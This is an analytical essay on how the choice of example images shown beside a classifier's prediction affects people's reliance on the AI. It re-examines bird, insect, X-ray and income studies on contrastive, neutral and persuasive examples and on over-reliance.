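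Nguyen and colleagues recruited lay volunteers from their own institution and introduced the program as a robot called Sam. In each of 30 trials, the volunteer saw a bird photograph, Sam's label and five training photographs, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Is this bird a Painted Bunting?" The sample screens also show Sam's confidence in the label, but no scores for other species. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted class, while the other saw one from each of the top five classes.

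| Measure | Five examples from the predicted class | One example from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| people | 33 | 27 |
| right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| wrong labels accepted | 77.72% | 50.69% |
| share of labels that were wrong | 53.0% | 49.9% |
| judgements that were right | 54.55% | 64.58% |

People who saw several species accepted far fewer wrong labels, as expected from the likelihood argument. They also rejected about one in five correct labels, compared with one in eleven in the other group.

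Part of the 10-percentage-point gain in overall accuracy arose because the people who saw only the predicted class happened to get more wrong labels, which were the ones they judged badly. If both groups had judged equal numbers of right and wrong labels, their accuracy would have been 56.6 and 64.5 percent, a difference of about 8 points.

Chance is still a poor explanation. Nguyen and colleagues give the means and standard deviations of the two groups but no significance test. The standard deviations for overall accuracy were 9.54 and 8.06 points, so the standard error of the difference is

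√(9.54²/33 + 8.06²/27) ≈ 2.3 points

The reported difference is more than four times as large. The adjusted difference is still about three standard errors, and the differences in acceptance are even clearer for both right and wrong labels.

A standard error doesn't show whether the groups were comparable to begin with. The researchers don't describe how they assigned people to the two displays, and they applied no formal quality checks beyond discarding unfinished sessions. They also give the group sizes as 33 and 27 in one place and 35 and 25 in another, though the number of recorded trials fits only the first pair. If keener volunteers ended up in one group, they would account for some of the difference. This seems unlikely to explain a 27-point drop in the acceptance of wrong labels, but it could easily explain a difference of two or three points.

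The people who saw only the predicted class also did worse than their counterparts in 2022, accepting 78 percent of wrong labels compared with 67 percent. The earlier participants were paid and had passed a qualifying round. The six representative photographs they saw before every trial may also have helped, as typical examples did in Ford and Keane's experiment with Kannada digits. The display that did worse in *PCNN* contained only close matches, so it was a rather weak form of normative explanation.

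The two displays also differed in how many pictures they showed of the predicted species. People who saw five species had only one picture of the predicted one, so they may have rejected some correct labels because of normal variation within the species. A display with fewer species and more pictures of each might lead people to reject fewer correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues chose five pictures to keep the display readable and to match earlier work, and did not test other ways of dividing them among species.

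### More doubt or better judgement

The people who saw several species may have become better at telling right labels from wrong ones, or they may have become more likely to reject any label, right or wrong. In a test where half the labels are wrong, either change raises the score of someone who starts out too trusting.

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Suppose a user forms an impression of how well the bird fits the label, and accepts the label if the fit is good enough for her. Her answers then depend on how different the impressions from right and wrong labels are, and on how good a fit she demands. The standard estimate of the difference is

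d′ = z(share of right labels accepted) − z(share of wrong labels accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A user who can't tell right labels from wrong ones has a d′ of zero, however trusting or cautious she is.

d′ is 1.34 − 0.76 = 0.58 for five examples from the predicted class and 0.83 − 0.02 = 0.82 for one example from each of five classes. So people judged the labels somewhat better when they saw several species, but they were not good at it in either case.

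The same model gives a rough estimate of how much the extra caution contributed. If the users with predicted-class examples had kept their d′ of 0.58 but had become as cautious as the other group, their accuracy in an evenly divided test would have risen from 56.6 to about 60.4 percent. The other group reached 64.5 percent, so by this estimate about half the gain came from caution and about half from better judgement. The calculation assumes that users' impressions of right and wrong labels follow bell curves with the same spread, and it uses group averages, so the exact split is not reliable.

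The difference between caution and better judgement matters to a designer because a sentence on the screen warning users that half of the labels are wrong might have produced much of the caution without any change to the pictures. Better judgement has to come from the pictures, or from something like the boxes in the 2022 study. An experiment with a third group, who saw the warning and five examples from the predicted class, would show how much the examples from competing species contribute.

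### When most labels are right

About half the labels in the experiment were wrong by design, but the same program would be right 88.59 percent of the time in ordinary use. The table applies the experiment's acceptance rates to 1,000 ordinary photographs and adds a user who accepts every label.

| User | Right labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Right decisions |
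|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts every label | 886 | 0 | 114 | 0 | 886 |
| sees five examples from the predicted class | 806 | 80 | 89 | 25 | 831 |
| sees one example from each of five classes | 707 | 179 | 58 | 56 | 763 |

The user who sees several species makes the fewest right decisions, which reverses the ranking from the experiment. The ranking was also reversed for the invented trusting and cautious users.

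To find where the two displays break even, let a be the share of labels that are right and set the two accuracies equal:

0.910a + 0.223(1 − a) = 0.798a + 0.493(1 − a)

The solution is a ≈ 0.71. Below that share, accuracy is higher with one example from each of five classes, and above it, with five examples from the predicted class. But accepting every label becomes more accurate than using either display at almost exactly the same point. So this calculation gives no real support for showing predicted-class examples, because when they beat the mixed examples, a user who only wants to be right as often as possible would do about as well or better by accepting every label.

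Few people who check an AI's labels care only about being right as often as possible. With the mixed examples, people catch 31 more errors per 1,000 photographs than with examples from the predicted class, but they also reject 99 more correct labels. The mixed examples are therefore worth showing if accepting a wrong label is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is unlikely for somebody sorting holiday photographs of birds. It is much more plausible in a clinic where a rejected label only means that a second doctor takes a look, though doctors checking X-rays would have different acceptance rates from students checking birds. Nguyen and colleagues warn that showing several candidates could reduce users' confidence enough to harm decisions, especially urgent ones with high stakes.

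The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate program, which may not be true. Participants in *Play MNIST For Me!* trusted the classifier less when it was wrong more often, so people who see few wrong labels would probably accept more labels overall. They would then accept some of the 179 right labels in the last row, but also some of the 56 wrong ones.

A more practical remedy is to ask people only about doubtful labels. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) estimated the accuracy of accepting the AI's most confident labels and leaving the rest to people. On ImageNet, this combination was 2.11 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, averaged over four classifiers. On birds, the average gain was only 0.02 points, and with plain neighbours from the predicted class, accuracy fell by 0.74 points. People can correct a doubtful teapot label because they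 know what a teapot looks like, but most don't know flycatchers well enough to correct those labels.

The researchers did not test this arrangement with one neighbour from each probable class. The break-even point suggests that showing those neighbours would suit this arrangement, because the program would be correct less often on the photographs it passed on. Those photographs would also be harder than average for people, so the acceptance rates from the experiment might be too optimistic.

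### Naming the rival answers without showing examples

If the benefit comes from learning that other answers are possible, a designer could list the competing classes without pictures. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using written questions on subjects from advanced science to spotting deception in conversations. On questions where OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

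On the 122 questions in the final test, people were right 28.4 percent of the time without help and 38.3 percent of the time with the two answers. The AI alone was right 37.7 percent of the time, so people with help beat it by less than one question. Help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right (p = 0.006). When the AI's answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

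Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance. They also looked at individual answers and found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. If people generally do this, naming one competing label will do little to help them correct a wrong one.

But their figures support the conclusion less firmly than it may seem. The two p-values imply standard errors of roughly 6 and 4 points, so the gap of about 12 points between the gains is only around 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. Also, if people were simply copying the AI, one would expect the help to make them worse on questions the AI got wrong, and it didn't. And no group saw the AI's first answer alone, so the experiment couldn't have detected even a large reduction in over-reliance from adding the second answer.

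The help also differed in kind from an example, because each of the AI's answers came with an explanation the AI had written, which can be persuasive even when it is wrong. A training photograph of an Elegant Tern is evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning, though the AI's scores determine whether the user sees it. She can compare the bill in the photograph with the bill of the bird in front of her. With only the words "Elegant Tern", she could make that comparison only if she already knew the species.

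For bird labels, names alone would probably make people more cautious without helping them judge. Someone who reads that Sam also considered four other species learns that the label might be wrong, but not how to tell which labels to doubt. Adding a group who see only the five names to the *PCNN* experiment would help test this, because their d′ could be compared directly with that of people who see the pictures. Shuffling the order of the pictures would also be useful, in case people anchor on the first one.

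### Neighbours that the AI has mislabelled

The examples so far show only their training-set labels. A designer can also show what the AI predicted for each example. If one of the new bird's nearest neighbours is a photograph of an Elegant Tern that the AI called a Caspian Tern, the user learns that the AI has already made this mistake on a similar bird. She can understand this warning even if she can't tell the two species apart.

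Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used examples of this kind in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes from tables of personal details and classifying short biographies. With each AI prediction, participants saw one of two kinds of explanation. One scored how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The other showed two similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

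The feature scores did not make people more accurate than they had been without AI and led them to accept more wrong predictions. With the examples, people relied less on wrong predictions and were more accurate than people or the AI working alone.

From what participants said, Chen and colleagues identified three ways people came to overrule the AI. Some had a strong hunch about the answer before they considered the prediction, some noticed that the explanation relied on features they thought irrelevant, and some inferred from the AI's limitations that this particular prediction was unreliable. The examples suited the third route especially well, because a similar case that the AI got wrong is direct evidence of a limitation. They also interfered less with people's first impressions than the feature scores did.

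This is a small study, and its authors call the numerical analysis exploratory. They chose the 26 participants from 237 volunteers to get a range of experience with machine learning, but 42 percent of the participants considered themselves experts in it, and they may have been quicker than others to see what a mislabelled neighbour implies. Thinking aloud may also have made everyone pay closer attention. The comparison between the two explanations is fair, since both came with the AI's prediction. The study can't separate the effect of the neighbours' correct answers from the effect of the AI's predictions for them, because participants always saw both.

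In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to report that contrasting examples from different classes benefit people's decisions. They list Chen and colleagues among the researchers who showed examples only from the predicted class. Yet Chen and colleagues describe their examples as similar cases shown with both the prediction and the correct answer, and they mention no such restriction. If some of those cases came from a competing class, people had already benefited from a contrast, even though nobody had planned one for every item. It is safer to claim only that *PCNN* deliberately showed one image from each competing class, compared this with showing the same number of images from the predicted class, and found that it improved decisions. Earlier work with planned contrasts, such as the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, had not found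 a significant gain of that sort.

Some recent evidence appears to support Chen and colleagues, but it comes from language models rather than people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave 14 models an adapted version of the income task under three conditions: no AI advice, advice with feature scores, and advice with two nearest neighbours. In the original experiment, people were most accurate with neighbours and least accurate with feature scores. For all 14 models, the ranking of the conditions correlated positively with the human ranking.

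With only three conditions, a random ranking would correlate positively with the human one half the time, and only four of the models reproduced the human order exactly. The models' results are also unlikely to be independent, since the models learn from much the same text. Kenny and colleagues did not use the biography task as a main test because the models did so well on it without advice that there was little left to improve. They were asking whether models can stand in for people, so they took the human result as the standard. Agreement with it is therefore evidence about the models, and only slight evidence that another group of people would behave as the first 26 did.

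Nguyen and colleagues note that a classifier like theirs is typically close to 100 percent accurate on the bird photographs it was trained on. A search of the training set would therefore find almost no mislabelled neighbours, and users would see a nearly perfect record beside labels that are wrong more than one time in ten. The designer would instead have to search labelled photographs kept out of the training set. If the AI had mislabelled two of the five closest, the user would know that it had labelled 60 percent of these similar birds correctly, whatever its overall accuracy.

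## Showing examples from every class and withholding the AI's label

In the bird experiments, people judged a label that the AI had given. A designer can instead leave the label out, show an example from each class and let the user choose the class. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of choosing those examples in two tasks. In one, people decided whether an insect was a butterfly or a moth, and in the other, whether a chest X-ray showed pneumonia. Users see no label to accept or reject, so over-reliance means choosing the class that the network wrongly predicted.

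### Three rules for choosing the examples

Let ŷ be the predicted class and c the other class. NN(x, D_y) stands for the training item in class y that is nearest to the new item x in the network's last-layer representation space, and FN(x, D_y) for the furthest one. The three rules are:

- justification: NN(x, D_ŷ), shown with the label ŷ
- neutral support: NN(x, D_y) for every class y, with no label for the item
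- persuasive support: NN(x, D_ŷ) and FN(x, D_c)

Justification is the normative display that decision aids usually use. Neutral support adds a comparative example and omits the network's predicted label. Persuasive support also shows examples from both classes, but the one from the competing class is the example least like the item.

Suppose the item is a brightly coloured moth that the network takes for a butterfly. The nearest butterfly in the training set is at distance 3.0 and the nearest moth at 3.4, while the furthest butterfly is at 8.4 and the furthest moth at 9.0. Suppose also that the user perceives these distances as the network does, and answers "butterfly" with probability

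1 / (1 + exp(d_butterfly − d_moth))

where the two distances are those of the pictures on her screen. All these numbers are invented.

| Rule | Butterfly shown | Moth shown | Chance that she answers "butterfly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| justification | nearest (3.0) | none | nothing to compare, but she sees the label "butterfly" |
| neutral | nearest (3.0) | nearest (3.4) | 60% |
| persuasive | nearest (3.0) | furthest (9.0) | over 99% |
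| persuasive, if the network had predicted "moth" | furthest (8.4) | nearest (3.4) | under 1% |

Only the picture of the moth changes between the second and third rows, and a close call becomes a near certainty. If the network had predicted "moth", the same rule would have pushed her just as hard towards the right answer. Every picture is genuine and correctly labelled, but the selection, which she can't see, misleads her.

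The ratio of the two nearest distances is itself useful. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a "trust score" that compares a classifier's prediction with the nearest training items. As *MACEst* (2021) explains, a score of 1 means the item is equally close to the predicted class and to the others, and 2 means it is twice as close to the predicted class. Jiang and colleagues found that very high scores identified right predictions, and very low scores wrong ones, more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. The moth in the example scores 3.4/3.0, or about 1.1, which is a reason for doubt, but the persuasive pair makes the score look like 3.

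### Why the network's neighbours may not look similar

All three rules assume that pictures close together in the representation space also look alike to people. Training a network on labels does little to ensure this. It teaches the network to separate butterflies from moths, but not to place similar butterflies closer together than dissimilar ones.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, as training continues, the variation within each class in the last layer shrinks relative to the differences between classes. If it shrank to nothing, all butterflies would occupy the same point and the choice of the nearest would be arbitrary. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, note that practical networks typically stop short of this. Some differences remain, but a person might not notice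 or care about them.

A study of chest X-rays shows how arbitrary the neighbours can be. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Pairs trained on labels shared only 6 to 10 percent of an X-ray's nearest neighbours, compared with 41 to 80 percent for pairs trained by other methods. So if a hospital retrained a label-trained network with a new seed, its doctors would see mostly different examples. The researchers also asked two radiologists which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no network agreed with their choices significantly more often than chance.

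A more accurate network won't necessarily have neighbours that seem more natural to people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Across many networks, accuracy on ImageNet had almost no correlation with how often a network's distances implied the same choice as people made (r = 0.099). The training data and the training objective mattered much more. Using people's choices to learn a simple transformation of a network's representation also improved its agreement with people on two other collections of human judgements. Networks can therefore learn something general about human similarity if they are trained on it.

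### Training on labels and human judgements together

Liu and colleagues collected such judgements from online workers, who saw a reference picture and said which of two others looked more like it. Eighty people supplied 4,000 judgements of insects, and 100 people supplied 2,000 of X-rays. Call the reference xʳ, the picture chosen as closer x⁺ and the other one x⁻. The network then learns by reducing this combined loss:

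λ · Σ −log p(y | x) + (1 − λ) · Σ max(d(xʳ, x⁺) − d(xʳ, x⁻) + 1, 0)

The first sum runs over the labelled pictures and is the ordinary loss for a classifier. It is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability p. The second sum runs over the human judgements. If x⁺ is at distance 2.0 from the reference and x⁻ at 2.4, the order is right but the loss is still 0.6, because the gap is only 0.4 and the formula requires at least 1. Training keeps adjusting the distances until the gap reaches 1, and then the judgement adds nothing to the loss.

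The weight λ sets the balance between the labels and the human judgements. At λ = 1 the judgements have no effect and the result is an ordinary classifier, while at λ = 0 the network learns only similarity and can't classify. The researchers used 0.5. Adding the judgements lowered accuracy slightly or not at all. Their insect classifiers were right 97.5 percent of the time with or without the judgements, and their X-ray classifiers were right about 97 percent of the time with labels alone and 95 to 97 percent with both.

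Liu and colleagues object to training a second network just to find lookalikes, though this would be easier and would leave the classifier unchanged. They argue that the examples would then come from a different representation from the one behind the label, so they could look convincing but have nothing to do with the prediction. Using a single network for both tasks avoids this.

People judged a picture to be more like one from the wrong class in about 16 percent of the insect judgements and 21 percent of the X-ray judgements. The researchers also trained versions of the network without these judgements. Because discarding them might indirectly give the network more label information, the researchers tested the effect of such information in a simulation, using drawings of two fictional insects and an artificial "person" whose idea of similarity they controlled. With neutral support from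 an ordinary classifier, this simulated person was right 89.7 percent of the time. Using judgements derived from the labels alone lowered that to 72.3 percent. Using only judgements in which both candidates came from the same class, which contained no label information, raised it to 96.0 percent. In the simulation, at least, the gain came from information about similarity.

### The butterfly and X-ray experiments

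For the insect experiment, Liu and colleagues used 200 photographs of two species of butterfly and two of moth, and kept 40 of them for testing. Thirty online workers per display went through the test photographs. The X-ray experiment used a collection of 3,166 images, half of them showing pneumonia. The 252 people who passed the attention checks, roughly 50 per display, had no medical training beyond a short introduction to chest X-rays. Nobody in either experiment saw the network's label, and the examples appeared in random order.

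| Examples shown | Network trained on | Right answers, insects | Right answers, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at random from each class | not applicable | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| neutral pair | labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| neutral pair | labels and human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| persuasive pair | labels only | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| persuasive pair | labels and human judgements | 97.8% | 90.0% |

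The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report gains over random examples of 17.8 percentage points for insects and 13.2 for pneumonia. In the introduction, they also report gains of 34.8 and 15.3 points over neutral pairs from the network trained only on labels. The random baseline is fairer for a designer deciding whether nearest neighbours are worth the effort. The label-only network's insect pairs were significantly worse than random ones, which makes the gain over them larger. On X-rays, its pairs were about as useful as random ones.

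The accuracy figures may well be right, but the supporting results leave the reason for them unclear. The researchers also showed people the examples each network chose as nearest from the predicted class, and asked which looked closer to the item. People preferred the new network's insects only 53 percent of the time, and its X-rays 52 percent, which was not significantly different from an even split. These differences are tiny compared with the 35-point gain in accuracy, so most of the gain would have to come from the examples of the other class, which no real people compared. According to a simulated judge, the new network's choices from the other class were closer to the item in 97.5 percent of cases, which should have made the decision harder.

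The insect figures are also less certain than their tiny p-values suggest. Those values allow for differences between participants, but every participant saw the same 40 photographs, with neighbours from one trained version of each network, so a few unlucky neighbours would have misled many of them. A second training run might have produced quite different pairs, because changing the seed changed the neighbours so much in Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' X-ray networks. The X-ray gain is smaller but probably more reliable, because it comes from a larger collection and a harder task.

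### What withholding the label changes

The experiments don't show whether withholding the label is better, because no group saw it. Liu and colleagues tested justification only by asking people which examples looked closer, not by asking them to make decisions. There was also no group that worked without examples.

The argument for withholding the AI's label comes from research on other kinds of evidence. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed "evaluative AI", which need not recommend an answer. It helps users rule out unlikely options and gives them evidence for and against the ones they want to examine. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments on this idea. People who received evidence for each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than people who received a recommendation with an explanation.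 However, they were slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right.

The same trade-off appeared when bird-watchers saw several species, and it is encouraging for neutral support. But those experiments presented evidence as weights for and against each hypothesis, not as pictures. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a fuller design that adds a group with no AI and a group with both a recommendation and evidence. Without the no-AI group, a researcher can't tell whether the evidence helped people or the recommendation harmed them.

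Leaving out the label doesn't always hide the prediction. *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that finds earlier tissue slides similar to a new one. With it, four readers' average accuracy rose from 68 to 86 percent, and they agreed with one another more often. This is an open search, so the retrieved slides can all have the same diagnosis. On one test set, the most common diagnosis among the five closest slides was right 92 percent of the time. A pathologist who counts the diagnoses in effect gets a prediction, even if the screen doesn't show one. Neutral support prevents this by showing exactly one picture from each class.

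### Whether the nearest examples are neutral

Liu and colleagues call their second rule neutral because it treats every class alike and leaves the decision to the user. They also want the examples to show how the network separates the classes. These aims conflict whenever the item is nearer to one class than to the other in the representation space. If the user's sense of similarity matches the network's, she will find the same class closer and choose the network's label, even when it is wrong. Training the network on human judgements makes this more likely.

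Applying the same rule to each class can also favour one of them. The nearest of 5,000 healthy X-rays will usually be a closer match than the nearest of 50 X-rays of a rare disease, simply because there are more to choose from. If the items in each class are spread over a region with m dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest of n items shrinks roughly in proportion to

n^(−1/m)

With ten dimensions, having a hundred times as many pictures brings the nearest one about 1.6 times closer. A patient with the rare disease may then look more like the healthy example than the diseased one. The researchers avoided this problem by using equal numbers of healthy and pneumonia X-rays, but a hospital's archive would rarely be so balanced. The user also can't tell whether a poor match comes from a gap in the archive or from the wrong class.

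Some classes are also more varied than others. Suppose all butterflies of one species look nearly identical, while the moths vary widely. A new insect differs equally from the nearest butterfly and the nearest moth. That much difference is normal among the moths but would be very unusual among the butterflies, so the insect is probably a moth. A user who sees only one picture from each class can't tell how much each class varies.

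People who have learned two categories can take into account how much each one varies. Yang and Wu (2014), in *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli*, describe a tendency to put an item midway between two categories into the more variable one, but say that researchers seldom observe this when the categories are perceptual. So people might not adjust for variability even when they see several examples from each class.

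Each example also affects how people see the other's features. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) studied how people judge similarity when other pictures are in view. When people saw a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart with a deer as the context, they picked the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignored the deer picked the dog, apparently because the other two were vehicles. Models that took the context into account predicted people's choices better. A fixed distance between two pictures can't capture this effect of context. Similarly, a dull brown moth beside a bright butterfly could draw attention to the colour of a new insect, while an equally bright moth would make colour useless and might lead the user to look at the antennae.

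When an item lies near the boundary between classes, Liu and colleagues warn that the item and both examples may look too similar for anyone to choose. They suggest that more distant examples might make the difference easier to see. This would help only if the designer chose examples equally far away in both classes, since the persuasive rule works by choosing a more distant example in just one. They tested only two classes. For 200 species of bird, one example per class means 200 pictures, and any shortlist would bring the network's scores back into the selection.

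A neutral pair is therefore neutral only in that the designer hasn't chosen the pictures to favour the prediction. The user would be better off knowing how many pictures the search covered and how far away the nearest ones were.

### When the AI is more accurate than the person

Persuasive pairs led to the most correct answers in both experiments. Liu and colleagues included them to test the representations, but advise against using them because the pairs encourage people to follow the prediction and would probably cause over-reliance.

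Their experiments could hardly have detected the harm. An accuracy of 97.5 percent on 40 insects means one mistake, so people who always followed the network would have scored about as well as those who saw the persuasive pairs. On X-rays, the network was wrong about 3 percent of the time. If people followed the persuasive pair with the same probability f whether the prediction was right or wrong, then

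0.97f + 0.03(1 − f) = 0.90

and f is about 0.93. On this assumption, people gave the wrong answer on 93 percent of the X-rays that the network misclassified, yet those errors took less than 3 points off their overall accuracy.

The harm would be visible with a less accurate network. At the same f, people shown persuasive pairs would be right 67 percent of the time if the network were right 70 percent of the time. If people shown neutral pairs still scored 79.1 percent, they would do better than those shown persuasive pairs whenever the network's accuracy was below about 84 percent. That assumption is generous, because a worse network would also choose worse examples.

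The case for persuasion is that people often lower the accuracy of a good AI by overruling it. In *Empowering Humans with Machines*, Liu (2024) found that when cases resembled the AI's training data, people working with the AI made less accurate predictions about defendants and short biographies than the AI did alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar result for tutoring decisions, where teams mostly fell below the AI's accuracy of 80 percent. Novices, who trusted the AI's suggestions more, were more accurate overall but also accepted more of its mistakes. If only accuracy matters, a display that makes people overrule the AI less often looks like an improvement.

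But a designer with a very accurate network has simpler ways to get right answers, such as showing the label with its measured accuracy or leaving the decision to the network. People who saw the best persuasive pairs were right on 90 percent of the X-rays, but they would have been right on about 97 percent if they had always adopted the network's label. Designers usually keep a person involved because somebody should be responsible for the decision and because she may catch errors. She can't serve either purpose if the choice of pictures largely determines her answer.

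Persuasion would also do the most harm on unfamiliar cases. In Liu's experiments, the AI was less accurate on cases unlike its training data, and the gap between the AI and the teams was generally smaller. In the tasks about defendants, people were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions on such cases. A person's independent judgement is most useful on these cases, and a persuasive pair would work against it.

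People can sometimes resist persuasion when they recognise it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by written explanations of varying persuasiveness. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but reliance seemed to taper off as the writing became more persuasive, perhaps because people found the most extreme versions unconvincing. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Readers can notice when a written explanation is overdone, but they can't tell from a photograph of a moth that the program chose it for being unlike the insect in question. A caption saying so would let them discount the photograph, and would probably remove much of its effect.
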